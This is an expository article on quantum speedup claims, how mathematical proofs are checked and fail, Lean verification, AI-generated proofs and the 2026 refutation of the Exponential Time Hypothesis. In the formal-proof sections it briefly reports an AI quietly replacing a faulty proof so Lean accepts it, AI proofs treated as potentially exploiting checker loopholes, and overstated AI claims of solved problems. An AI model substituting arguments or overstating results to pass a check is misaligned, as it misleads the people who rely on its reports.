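Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that ρ⁴ is optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof. The hard matrices have about ρ² rows and ρ² columns, or about ρ⁴ entries, so an ordinary algorithm can do little better than read them all. If ρ is 1,000, an ordinary algorithm needs about a trillion lookups and a quantum computer needs about a thousand.

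This remaining advantage may matter. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite estimates that a quadratic speedup, in which the ordinary algorithm's running time is the square of the quantum algorithm's, will not make up for the overhead of error correction on early quantum computers, whereas a fourth-power speedup is much more promising. Dequantization refuted the claim of an exponential speedup for these problems, but it did not rule out every useful quantum speedup.

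### The same input for both sides

Recommendation is a problem in linear algebra, not combinatorial search. A user can receive only n recommendations, and the difficulty is choosing one without reading all the data. A SAT formula is usually short enough to read in full, but the number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable. Tang's algorithm therefore gives no reason to expect faster SAT solvers.

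The lesson about fair comparisons does carry over. If a quantum algorithm may prepare states from stored data, Tang recommends comparing it with ordinary algorithms that may take length-squared samples from the same data. For example, to find one very large entry hidden among n others, an ordinary algorithm that can only look up entries needs a number of lookups proportional to n, but one that can take length-squared samples needs only a constant number of them. When only the quantum computer has the tree, much of its measured advantage may come from the tree.

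In combinatorial search, the equivalent of the tree might be an already simplified formula or a good starting assignment, like the one that removed most of CPLEX's disadvantage in one of Kipu Quantum's tests. The two algorithms should also produce the same kind of output. Kerenidis and Prakash pointed out that some earlier quantum algorithms for linear equations produce a quantum state from which a user can only draw samples, while an ordinary program would write out the solution.

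### Max-E3LIN2: a lead of five months

Within combinatorial search, the clearest case is Max-E3LIN2. The input is a list of parity constraints, each an equation such as x1 + x4 + x7 = 1 (mod 2) with exactly three variables that can be 0 or 1. The task is to satisfy as many equations as possible. A random assignment satisfies half of them on average, and guaranteeing any fixed fraction above half is NP-hard in general, even if some assignment satisfies nearly all of them.

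A better guarantee is possible if each variable appears in at most D equations. The best ordinary algorithm in 2014 guaranteed satisfying a fraction 1/2 + c/D of the equations, for some constant c. In December of that year, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann applied their quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) to the problem and proved a guarantee of 1/2 + c/D^(3/4), with a different constant. QAOA alternates between operations that favour good assignments and operations that mix assignments. For a while, a quantum algorithm had the best known guarantee for a natural problem in combinatorial optimization.

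In May 2015 Barak and nine colleagues published an ordinary algorithm that guarantees satisfying at least a fraction 1/2 + c/√D of the equations. No algorithm can improve on this guarantee except by raising the constant c, because some lists of equations have no better solution.

| Algorithm | Guaranteed fraction | Gain over 1/2 at D = 10,000, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before 2014 | 1/2 + c/D | 1/10,000 |
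| Quantum, 2014 | 1/2 + c/D^(3/4) | 1/1,000 |
| Ordinary, 2015 | 1/2 + c/√D | 1/100 |

One would expect the √D from taking majorities. If the other variables have random values, each equation that contains x1 is satisfied by either x1 = 0 or x1 = 1, much like a coin toss. Among D tosses, one side typically leads by about √D. Setting x1 to the majority value therefore satisfies more than half of its equations, by a margin of about 1/√D. The hard part is making such choices for many variables at once without spoiling the equations they share.

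Farhi and colleagues later improved their analysis to 1/2 + 1/(101 √D ln D), which is still lower than the ordinary algorithm's guarantee for large D. The quantum and ordinary algorithms received the same list of equations, whereas Kerenidis and Prakash had given the quantum computer better access to the input. The earlier ordinary guarantee was weak mainly because few people had tried to improve it. The quantum algorithm drew attention to the problem, and its lead lasted only about five months.

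### Decoded quantum interferometry

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), the strongest current claim in quantum optimization, has lasted longer. Jordan, Shutty and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an algorithm for satisfying as many constraints as possible. DQI prepares a superposition in which interference makes a measurement more likely to give a good solution. Preparing this state leaves behind unwanted data, which the computer has to erase without measuring it. Erasing the data amounts to decoding an error-correcting code, so DQI works best on problems whose codes are easy to decode.

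The main example is optimal polynomial intersection. The input is a list of m points, each with a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number. The corresponding codes are Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers have long known how to decode. If half of all values are allowed at each point and the decoder can correct ℓ errors, DQI is expected to satisfy this fraction of the constraints:

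1/2 + √((ℓ/m)(1 − ℓ/m))

Suppose there are 1,000 points and the polynomial has 100 coefficients. The code can correct 50 errors, so ℓ/m is 0.05 and DQI satisfies about 72% of the constraints. The best ordinary polynomial-time method known, Prange's algorithm, chooses the 100 coefficients to satisfy 100 constraints exactly and satisfies about half of the other 900 by chance, or 55% in total. Simulated annealing does no better on such instances, because every coefficient affects every constraint and the search gets almost no indication of which changes lead toward a better solution.

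Jordan, Wootters and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, describe this as a superpolynomial speedup over known ordinary algorithms. They have not proved that a fast ordinary algorithm is impossible, but the comparison does not depend on special access to data, because the quantum and ordinary algorithms receive the same points and sets. Anyone can check a solution by counting the constraints it satisfies. Maslov and Jordan (2025), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, calculate that instances which take ordinary computers about 2^N steps need about N quantum gates, up to logarithmic factors. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) describes another quantum approach to the problem, based on decoders that return a list of candidates instead of a single answer.

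The case is much weaker for problems without algebraic structure. Aaronson notes in *Quantum advantage for NP approximation?* that DQI applies to NP-hard problems only where the required approximation is loose enough that finding it is not NP-hard. In 2025 Parekh argued that DQI gives no quantum advantage for MaxCut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

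Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders*, studied random sparse problems, including a version of Max-E3LIN2 in which every variable appears in the same number of equations. Researchers commonly tackle these problems with local decoders, which work out each symbol of the code from a small neighbourhood around it. Augustino and colleagues proved that local decoders fail beyond a certain threshold. Methods from physics predict that simple ordinary algorithms, which change one variable at a time, work efficiently up to the same threshold.

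If that prediction is right, DQI with local decoders gives no exponential speedup for sampling good solutions to these problems, and its usual versions have no advantage in finding approximate ones. The prediction is still a conjecture, but in simulations by Augustino and colleagues, simulated annealing beat the limit for DQI in every case tested. DQI could still have an advantage with an efficient decoder that uses the whole code at once and works beyond the threshold, but nobody has found one.

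So far, the replies have narrowed the claim for DQI without refuting it. Optimal polynomial intersection remains a good candidate for a large quantum speedup, but a scheduling or routing problem would need similar algebraic structure to benefit.

### Smaller speedups under pressure

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys problems with good evidence of a more than quadratic quantum speedup. One of them resembles Max-E3LIN2, except that each equation has k variables and the equations are generated from a hidden assignment, with some errors. The task is to detect or recover that assignment. The standard ordinary method takes about n^ℓ steps, where ℓ is larger when there are fewer equations, and a quantum algorithm takes about n^(ℓ/4).

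A new ordinary algorithm has reduced the number of steps from n^ℓ to about n^(ℓ/2) when k is large enough. With n = 1,000 and ℓ = 8, the old method takes 10^24 steps, the new one 10^12 and the quantum algorithm 10^6, ignoring smaller factors. For large k, the quantum speedup has fallen from a fourth power to a square, which may be too small to offset the overhead of error correction. The fourth-power speedup remains for small k.

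Kammerlander and colleagues also include random 8-SAT near the threshold where formulas stop being satisfiable. The running time of WalkSATlm, a strong ordinary local-search program, grows as 1.25^n. QAOA's estimated running time grows as 1.23^n, or 1.11^n with amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's search algorithm. Nearly all the gain comes from amplitude amplification, since the square root of 1.23 is about 1.11. The QAOA estimates rest on mathematical analysis and on experiments with small and medium-sized formulas.

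The survey compares QAOA only with practical solvers. The subexponential k-SAT algorithms of October 2026 beat even a running time of 1.11^n, but only on instances too large for anyone to run.

### Why Shor's and Grover's algorithms survive

Shor's algorithm, from 1994, finds the prime factors of a number N in polynomial time. It uses the fact that the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N eventually repeat. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period, 7² leaves the remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and uses interference to reveal the period.

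Tang's method doesn't apply here because the only input is N, a single number that quantum and ordinary computers can both read in full. There is no stored table for an ordinary computer to sample from. As of October 2026, the best ordinary method for factoring general numbers was still the number field sieve. According to Kammerlander and colleagues, its public record is an 829-bit number, which took about 2,700 core-years. Extrapolating from the formula for its running time gives more than 10^14 core-years for a 2,048-bit number.

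No theorem rules out a fast ordinary algorithm for factoring, and a proof that none exists would also show that P does not equal NP. The evidence against such an algorithm is that experts, with strong incentives from cryptography, have searched hard for decades and found only slower methods. Factoring is probably not NP-complete, so Shor's quantum factoring algorithm does not speed up SAT or scheduling.

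Grover's algorithm, from 1996, offers a smaller speedup, but one that has been proven. Suppose one of N candidates is correct and can be found only by testing candidates. An ordinary algorithm needs about N/2 tests on average, whereas Grover's needs about √N, and theorists have proved that neither kind of computer can do substantially better. Length-squared sampling would find the correct candidate immediately, but building the tree it needs would first require testing every candidate.

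The proof assumes that the algorithm can only test candidates, but a SAT solver can also read the formula. On a 3-SAT formula with n variables, Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2), or 1.414^n, steps, which is slower than the ordinary PPSZ algorithm's 1.307^n. Amplitude amplification reduces PPSZ's running time to its square root, about 1.143^n, but the subexponential algorithms of 2026 are faster still for large enough n. If clauses can have any length, no known ordinary algorithm has a growth rate below 2, so Grover's 2^(n/2) is still faster in theory. Whether it is faster in practice depends on the speed of the hardware. If each quantum step takes s times as long as an ordinary one, Grover's algorithm beats brute force only when the number of candidates, N, exceeds roughly s², or a trillion for s = 1 million.

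Disbelieving every quantum speedup would therefore have been right about recommendations and Max-E3LIN2 but wrong about factoring and black-box search. It is better to ask where the advantage comes from and how hard people have tried to match it. A speedup deserves suspicion if it depends on how the data are stored, as does a record on a problem that few people have studied. Advantages that come from the structure of the problem itself, such as the periods that Shor's algorithm finds, are more likely to last. DQI's advantage on polynomial intersection also comes from such structure, but researchers have had only since 2024 to try to match it.

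## How claimed proofs are checked, and how they fail

Kerenidis and Prakash's theorem remained correct after Tang's dequantization, but it became less significant. Other claims fail because the proof contains a mistake. Finding the mistake can take from a few days to more than a year, even when the claimant is an expert.

### Five claims by established researchers

| Claimant | Claim | What was wrong | Who found it | Time taken |
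|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinay Deolalikar, 2010 | P ≠ NP | The argument would make easy problems hard too | Neil Immerman and many others online | About a week |
| László Babai, 2015 | Graph isomorphism in quasipolynomial time | One part of the running-time analysis | Harald Helfgott | 13 months |
| Claus-Peter Schnorr, 2021 | Factoring fast enough to break RSA encryption | The method finds far too few useful relations | Léo Ducas | A few days |
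| Yilei Chen, 2024 | A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems | The last of nine steps | Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, independently | Eight days |
| Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou, 2025 | Some search problems require brute force | The proof considers only one type of algorithm | Eric Allender and Ryan Williams, among others | A rebuttal of an earlier version appeared in 2023 |

Deolalikar, of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, emailed his manuscript to a group of experts on 6 August 2010. He started from the clusters of solutions in random SAT formulas, which had also inspired survey propagation, and argued that no polynomial-time algorithm could handle such a complicated structure. But random systems of parity constraints have the same kind of clusters, and Gaussian elimination solves those systems quickly. On 12 August Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar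 had used, pointed out that part of the argument covered only a restricted class of polynomial-time algorithms. Deolalikar never published a repaired proof.

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. For n nodes, the best bound since 1983 had been roughly 2^(√n) steps, leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent. Babai, of the University of Chicago, claimed a bound of 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. Helfgott found a mistake in the proof while preparing a lecture explaining all of it. In January 2017 Babai withdrew the claim in favour of a weaker bound, still far better than the 1983 one, and five days later he restored the original claim with a corrected argument. The algorithm was never meant for practical use. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discusses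 a complaint by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi that the press had oversold its efficiency.

Schnorr, the inventor of a well-known digital signature scheme, claimed to factor 800-bit numbers in 8.4 × 10^10 arithmetic operations, or about a minute and a half at a billion per second. The number field sieve had needed thousands of core-years for a number of similar size. Schnorr's paper included no factored number to support the claim. Ducas, a cryptographer, programmed the method and found that it produced far too few of the relations it needed. In December 2022 a Chinese team nevertheless combined Schnorr's method with the quantum algorithm QAOA and suggested that a few hundred qubits could break RSA, without showing that the underlying method works on large numbers.

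Chen's paper was about solving linear equations that contain small random errors. New encryption standards rely on the difficulty of this problem for protection against quantum computers, so cryptographers read the paper at once. After Wu and Vidick found a bug in it, Chen confirmed the bug the same day and added a note that it had no known fix.

In the most recent case, *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* passed peer review at Frontiers of Computer Science, where one of its authors is a deputy editor-in-chief (Allender 2025, *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*). Its main theorem states that solving problems with n variables, each of which can take d values, requires more than d^(cn) steps for every c below 1, even if each constraint involves only two variables. But more than 20 years earlier, Williams had published an algorithm for the case with two-variable constraints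 that takes about d^(0.8n) steps. For 100 variables with ten values each, that is about 10^80 steps, while the theorem with c = 0.9 implies that more than 10^90 are needed.

Allender and Williams also found the flaw in the proof, which is that it assumes every algorithm reduces the problem to smaller ones in a particular way. Allender compares this with someone in the 1970s "proving" that linear programming is hard by considering only variants of the simplex method, just before Khachiyan found a different kind of algorithm.

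Xu and Zhou replied that Williams's algorithm needs exponential memory and that researchers exclude such algorithms when they discuss exact methods for these problems. Allender answered that the theorem does not mention memory and that Williams's paper has more than 500 citations. At most, the reply would support a weaker theorem about algorithms that use little memory, which the paper neither states nor proves. The editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he saw no evidence of misconduct, but agreed to publish an edited version of the criticism.

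Three of these claims could be refuted without following the proof. One implied that parity constraints are hard to solve, but they are easy. Another implied that Williams's algorithm could not exist, but it does. Schnorr's method failed when someone ran it. Babai's and Chen's papers had no error that could be detected this way, so someone had to read each proof as far as the faulty step.

### Aaronson's ten signs

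Experts cannot read every manuscript that closely. In 2008 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a list on his blog, "Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong", to help decide which ones deserve the effort. In shortened form, the signs are:

1. The authors did not use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics.
2. They misunderstand the question.
3. Their approach would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false.
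4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. Their claims get vaguer towards the end.
6. The paper plunges into technicalities without offering a new idea.
7. It does not build on earlier work.
8. It spends many pages on standard material.
9. It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences.
10. The techniques look too weak for the problem.

Deolalikar's paper shows the third sign, although he used TeX and built on earlier work. Before anyone had found a fatal error, Aaronson was confident enough that the proof was wrong to promise Deolalikar $200,000 of his own money if he won the million-dollar prize for the problem. About a week later, Aaronson published a second list, for P ≠ NP proofs. Its first question is whether the author can explain why the proof fails for easy relatives of SAT, such as parity constraints. Xu and Zhou's paper also shows the third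 sign, as well as the ninth because it discusses Wittgenstein.

Schnorr claimed in his paper to have destroyed RSA, which again matches the ninth sign. The tenth arguably applies too, because he had published the basic approach decades earlier and nobody had factored a large number with it. But a reader who judged the claim only by Schnorr's reputation would have believed it.

Chen's paper shows none of the signs, so the list wrongly passes it. Babai's paper also shows none, and his theorem turned out to be right, but the list did not reveal the error that Helfgott found. A paper that passes is worth reading carefully, but passing is little evidence that it is correct. The list can also reject a correct proof, and AI systems have now provided a striking example.

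### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A comparatively small component called the kernel makes the final check and is meant to reject any proof with a gap, whoever wrote it. Chen's ninth step could not have passed, and neither could Xu and Zhou's theorem. Lean would have been less useful for checking Schnorr's claim, because the running time rested on heuristic estimates that had to be tested by running the method.

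The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line Lean file stating that no natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, so no proof of it could pass.

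A true statement weaker than the headline is more dangerous, because its proof can be valid. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) reports an audit of a public campaign to multiply n-bit integers in fewer than n log n steps. Five of the campaign's ten targets were marked as proved, but only three of the proofs covered the full claim, and the other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 correct auxiliary theorems without advancing the open target. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's own Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

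How hard a statement is to check depends on the definitions behind it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement of one of OpenAI's results on the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, which human experts check. By contrast, the definitions behind a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines, according to the Xena post, whose author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

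AI can help with this but isn't reliable. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of one model's "formalized" verdicts were false positives on weakened statements. A stronger model never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the items that really had been formalized.

People also have to look at the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, because someone could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. One command lists the axioms behind a proof, and Mickus and Petkevičius accept only Lean's three standard ones. Under these, logically equivalent statements count as equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and objects can be merged if a given relation links them. The list also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

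Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ordinary set theory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall that it is consistent exactly if standard set theory is still consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. A contradiction in that extended theory would itself be a major discovery.

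### When the checker has a bug

Bugs in the kernel are a more practical concern. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

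An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week earlier. An up-to-date copy would have rejected it. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency. AI models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by a Lean developer.

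The official guide treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, meaning the code may exploit any loophole that gets a proof accepted. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person supplies a trusted formal statement, and the tool checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement, so people can review the statement and ignore the proof.

### The record of AI-produced proofs

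In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. A proof assistant would not have caught this, because it does not check whether a result is new.

Seven months later an OpenAI model found a genuine counterexample to a question Erdős had asked in 1946, and Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified it. Timothy Gowers wrote in commentary solicited by OpenAI that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*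 (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs that left no steps blank.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues give more figures:

- OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to the model, so the release covers roughly 9% of them.
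- It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.
- Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.
- By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 proofs.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the withdrawals came within 24 hours of the release. The Xena post attributes them to a sign error and adds that none of the three papers had Lean code. Five weeks after the release, the post still counted only three withdrawals. This was less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but experts had probably not yet read most of the rest closely.

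Lean code does not always cover the headline result either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically checked the formal statements across the release. Mickus and Petkevičius checked three of OpenAI's results on integer multiplication, and all three matched the full claims.

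### The Unique Games proof

One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the value of the other. If all constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the links. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which almost all constraints can hold from those in which hardly any can.

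The proof sets a limit on combinatorial search instead of speeding it up. In MaxCut, for example, a known polynomial-time algorithm always cuts at least 87.8% of the greatest possible number of links. The proof implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP.

The proof passes Lean's check, but experts found the paper almost unreadable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper introduces a bizarre error-correcting code, cites irrelevant work and uses earlier techniques without explaining how they get around known impossibility results.

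This matches the fourth of Aaronson's signs almost word for word, and the sixth fits as well. A referee in 2008 would have had good reason to put the paper aside. Moshkovitz still reconstructed parts of the argument by asking a model to combine claims from across the paper. Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the whole proof and got one, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases.

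### Does the formal proof match the written one?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that a Lean proof may have no bearing on the written proof it supposedly formalizes. Their main example is an earlier OpenAI result, from September 2026, which shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time.

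In one school-level example, a chatbot was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked to write that proof in Lean. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. If the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result, an AI system has an incentive to replace a faulty argument with one that works.

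Bastounis and colleagues found an estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper that controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs from its Lean version in both its final form and its proof. They also argue that no general procedure can translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops).

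They do not claim that the written proof is wrong and grant that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Mickus and Petkevičius, who cite their paper, explain that such mismatches cannot undermine the main theorem, because if the kernel accepts the complete proof, its intermediate results need no separate audit. The weaker estimate in the Lean proof was evidently strong enough for the rest of that proof. Bill Gasarch, writing on Computational Complexity, agrees that someone may formalize the wrong theorem, but notes that Lean has a good track record and expects people to read and repair the written proofs eventually.

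The objection gives no reason to doubt the headline theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives has to check the written proof. The argument about the halting problem concerns a procedure that would work for every possible text, but an expert can still compare one formal statement with one headline. For Navier–Stokes, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September of anyone outside OpenAI confirming that the Lean statements match the official prize problem.

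### What the old warning signs still show

Signs like Aaronson's work because people who write confusingly are often confused in their thinking. But AI models can write a correct proof very badly. Once a proof assistant has accepted a proof and someone has checked the statement and axioms, an unknown author, strange methods or poor exposition is no longer evidence against the theorem, though these can still make the proof harder to understand or build on.

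The old signs are still somewhat useful for judging results without a formal proof, though probably less so for papers by AI than for papers by people. The lack of a formal proof has also become a mild warning sign when the claimant is a company whose models can write one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A lone mathematician without access to such models deserves more patience.

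A formal proof also makes it more useful to know who checked what. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. AI agents found its proofs and wrote the Lean code. The human author states which results the code assumes without proof, and reports checking the main formal definitions and statements.

Two of Aaronson's signs have become more important, because they concern the gap between what a paper proves and what it claims. One is a claim that weakens towards the end of the paper, and the Lean equivalent is code that proves a corollary but not the main theorem. The other is talk of practical consequences, which deserves as much suspicion as ever because Lean checks only the theorem. For example, the best of the three multiplication results that Mickus and Petkevičius confirmed lowers the running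 time from n log n to n(log n)^(1−κ), with κ = 2^(−129). For numbers a trillion bits long, and ignoring constant factors, this saves about five steps in every 10^39.

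## When a proven improvement becomes useful: the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A multiplication algorithm that provably saves five steps in every 10^39 has no practical use. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a far deeper theorem, but its practical value also depends on how large the input must be before the new algorithm beats the old one.

### Two labs, one theorem

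On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted ETH, alongside results on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on quantum field theory. Anthropic published its own refutation the same night. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is time-stamped online at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, which was still the evening of the 26th in California.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both models found their algorithms on 16 October. Without human input, Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens (fragments of words), roughly the length of a hundred novels, to reach the core algorithm. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

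Both algorithms are deterministic, and both count a formula's satisfying assignments, which also settles whether it has any. Anthropic's algorithm handles 3-SAT. OpenAI's handles k-SAT for every fixed clause length k and needs only polynomial memory, so nobody can dismiss it for using exponential memory, as Xu and Zhou tried to do with Williams's algorithm. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the length of the formula, the running time in both papers is

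2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Because log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH had ruled out.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them. For ETH, it approached Ryan Williams of MIT, whose algorithm contradicts Xu and Zhou's theorem. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They found the first version of the ETH manuscript unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it before the release. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three invited other theorists to take part. According to 许's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), the group wants to produce a fully human-readable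 proof and plans to meet online before the end of 2026 and in person in 2027.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Both companies also released Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers exact counting for formulas with any fixed clause length, and it bounds memory as well as time. But its time bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper, as explained by Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. The exponents, without their constants, are:

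- n log log n / √log n in the paper
- n (log log n)² / √log n in the Lean proof

Both grow more slowly than n, so either one refutes ETH. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its paper's main theorem, which has the smaller exponent.

Novaknown objects that Anthropic relied on AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one. This matters less than it sounds, because people need to read only the formal statement and its definitions, and Anthropic deliberately kept that file short. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements. Szeider also examined OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after the announcement, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

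The Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine that reads and writes on tapes, whereas the papers state it for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who reproduced both proofs independently, pointed out on 26 October that the step between the two models was informal. On 6 November he reported computer checks that close this gap for both labs, although some connecting steps are still in prose. The gap was unlikely to hide a serious error, because an ordinary computer can imitate a tape machine step by step, and even a polynomial slowdown would keep the running time subexponential.

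### Three simpler proofs

Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a famous proof, but "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. Similarly, users of a proof assistant know that the theorem is true but may have no idea how to improve it. Writing five days before the ETH announcement, Fortnow hoped that people, with or without AI, would produce simpler and perhaps stronger versions of the new AI proofs.

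For ETH, this began within days, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof. Computational Complexity praises both for aiming at simplicity rather than the best bound, and recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal arguments.

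### How the algorithm works

Kintali's version is an exposition of OpenAI's proof. Its abstract, which Cook reproduces, names four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions, which turns a logical question into an algebraic one. For a given assignment, each clause has the value 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of these values is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products for all 2^n assignments gives the number of solutions. Algebra can sometimes evaluate such a sum without writing it out. For example, multiplying out (1 + x)^n gives 2^n terms, but calculating its value takes fewer than n multiplications.

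**Sparsification** reduces the number of clauses. A 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables can have more than a billion different clauses. If very many of them contain the literal x1, we can split the formula into two cases. Setting x1 to true removes all of these clauses, while setting it to false removes a literal from each, which makes them easier to handle. A similar split works when many clauses share two literals. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed around 2000 that repeating such splits turns any k-SAT formula with n variables into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. We can make ε as small as we like, but C grows as ε shrinks.

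**Bounded occurrences** means that no variable appears in more than a fixed number of clauses. A standard way to achieve this is to try all values of the variables that appear more than 3C/δ times. A formula with Cn clauses of three literals contains at most 3Cn literals, so there are at most δn such variables. Trying all their values multiplies the work by at most 2^(δn), and δ can again be as small as one likes.

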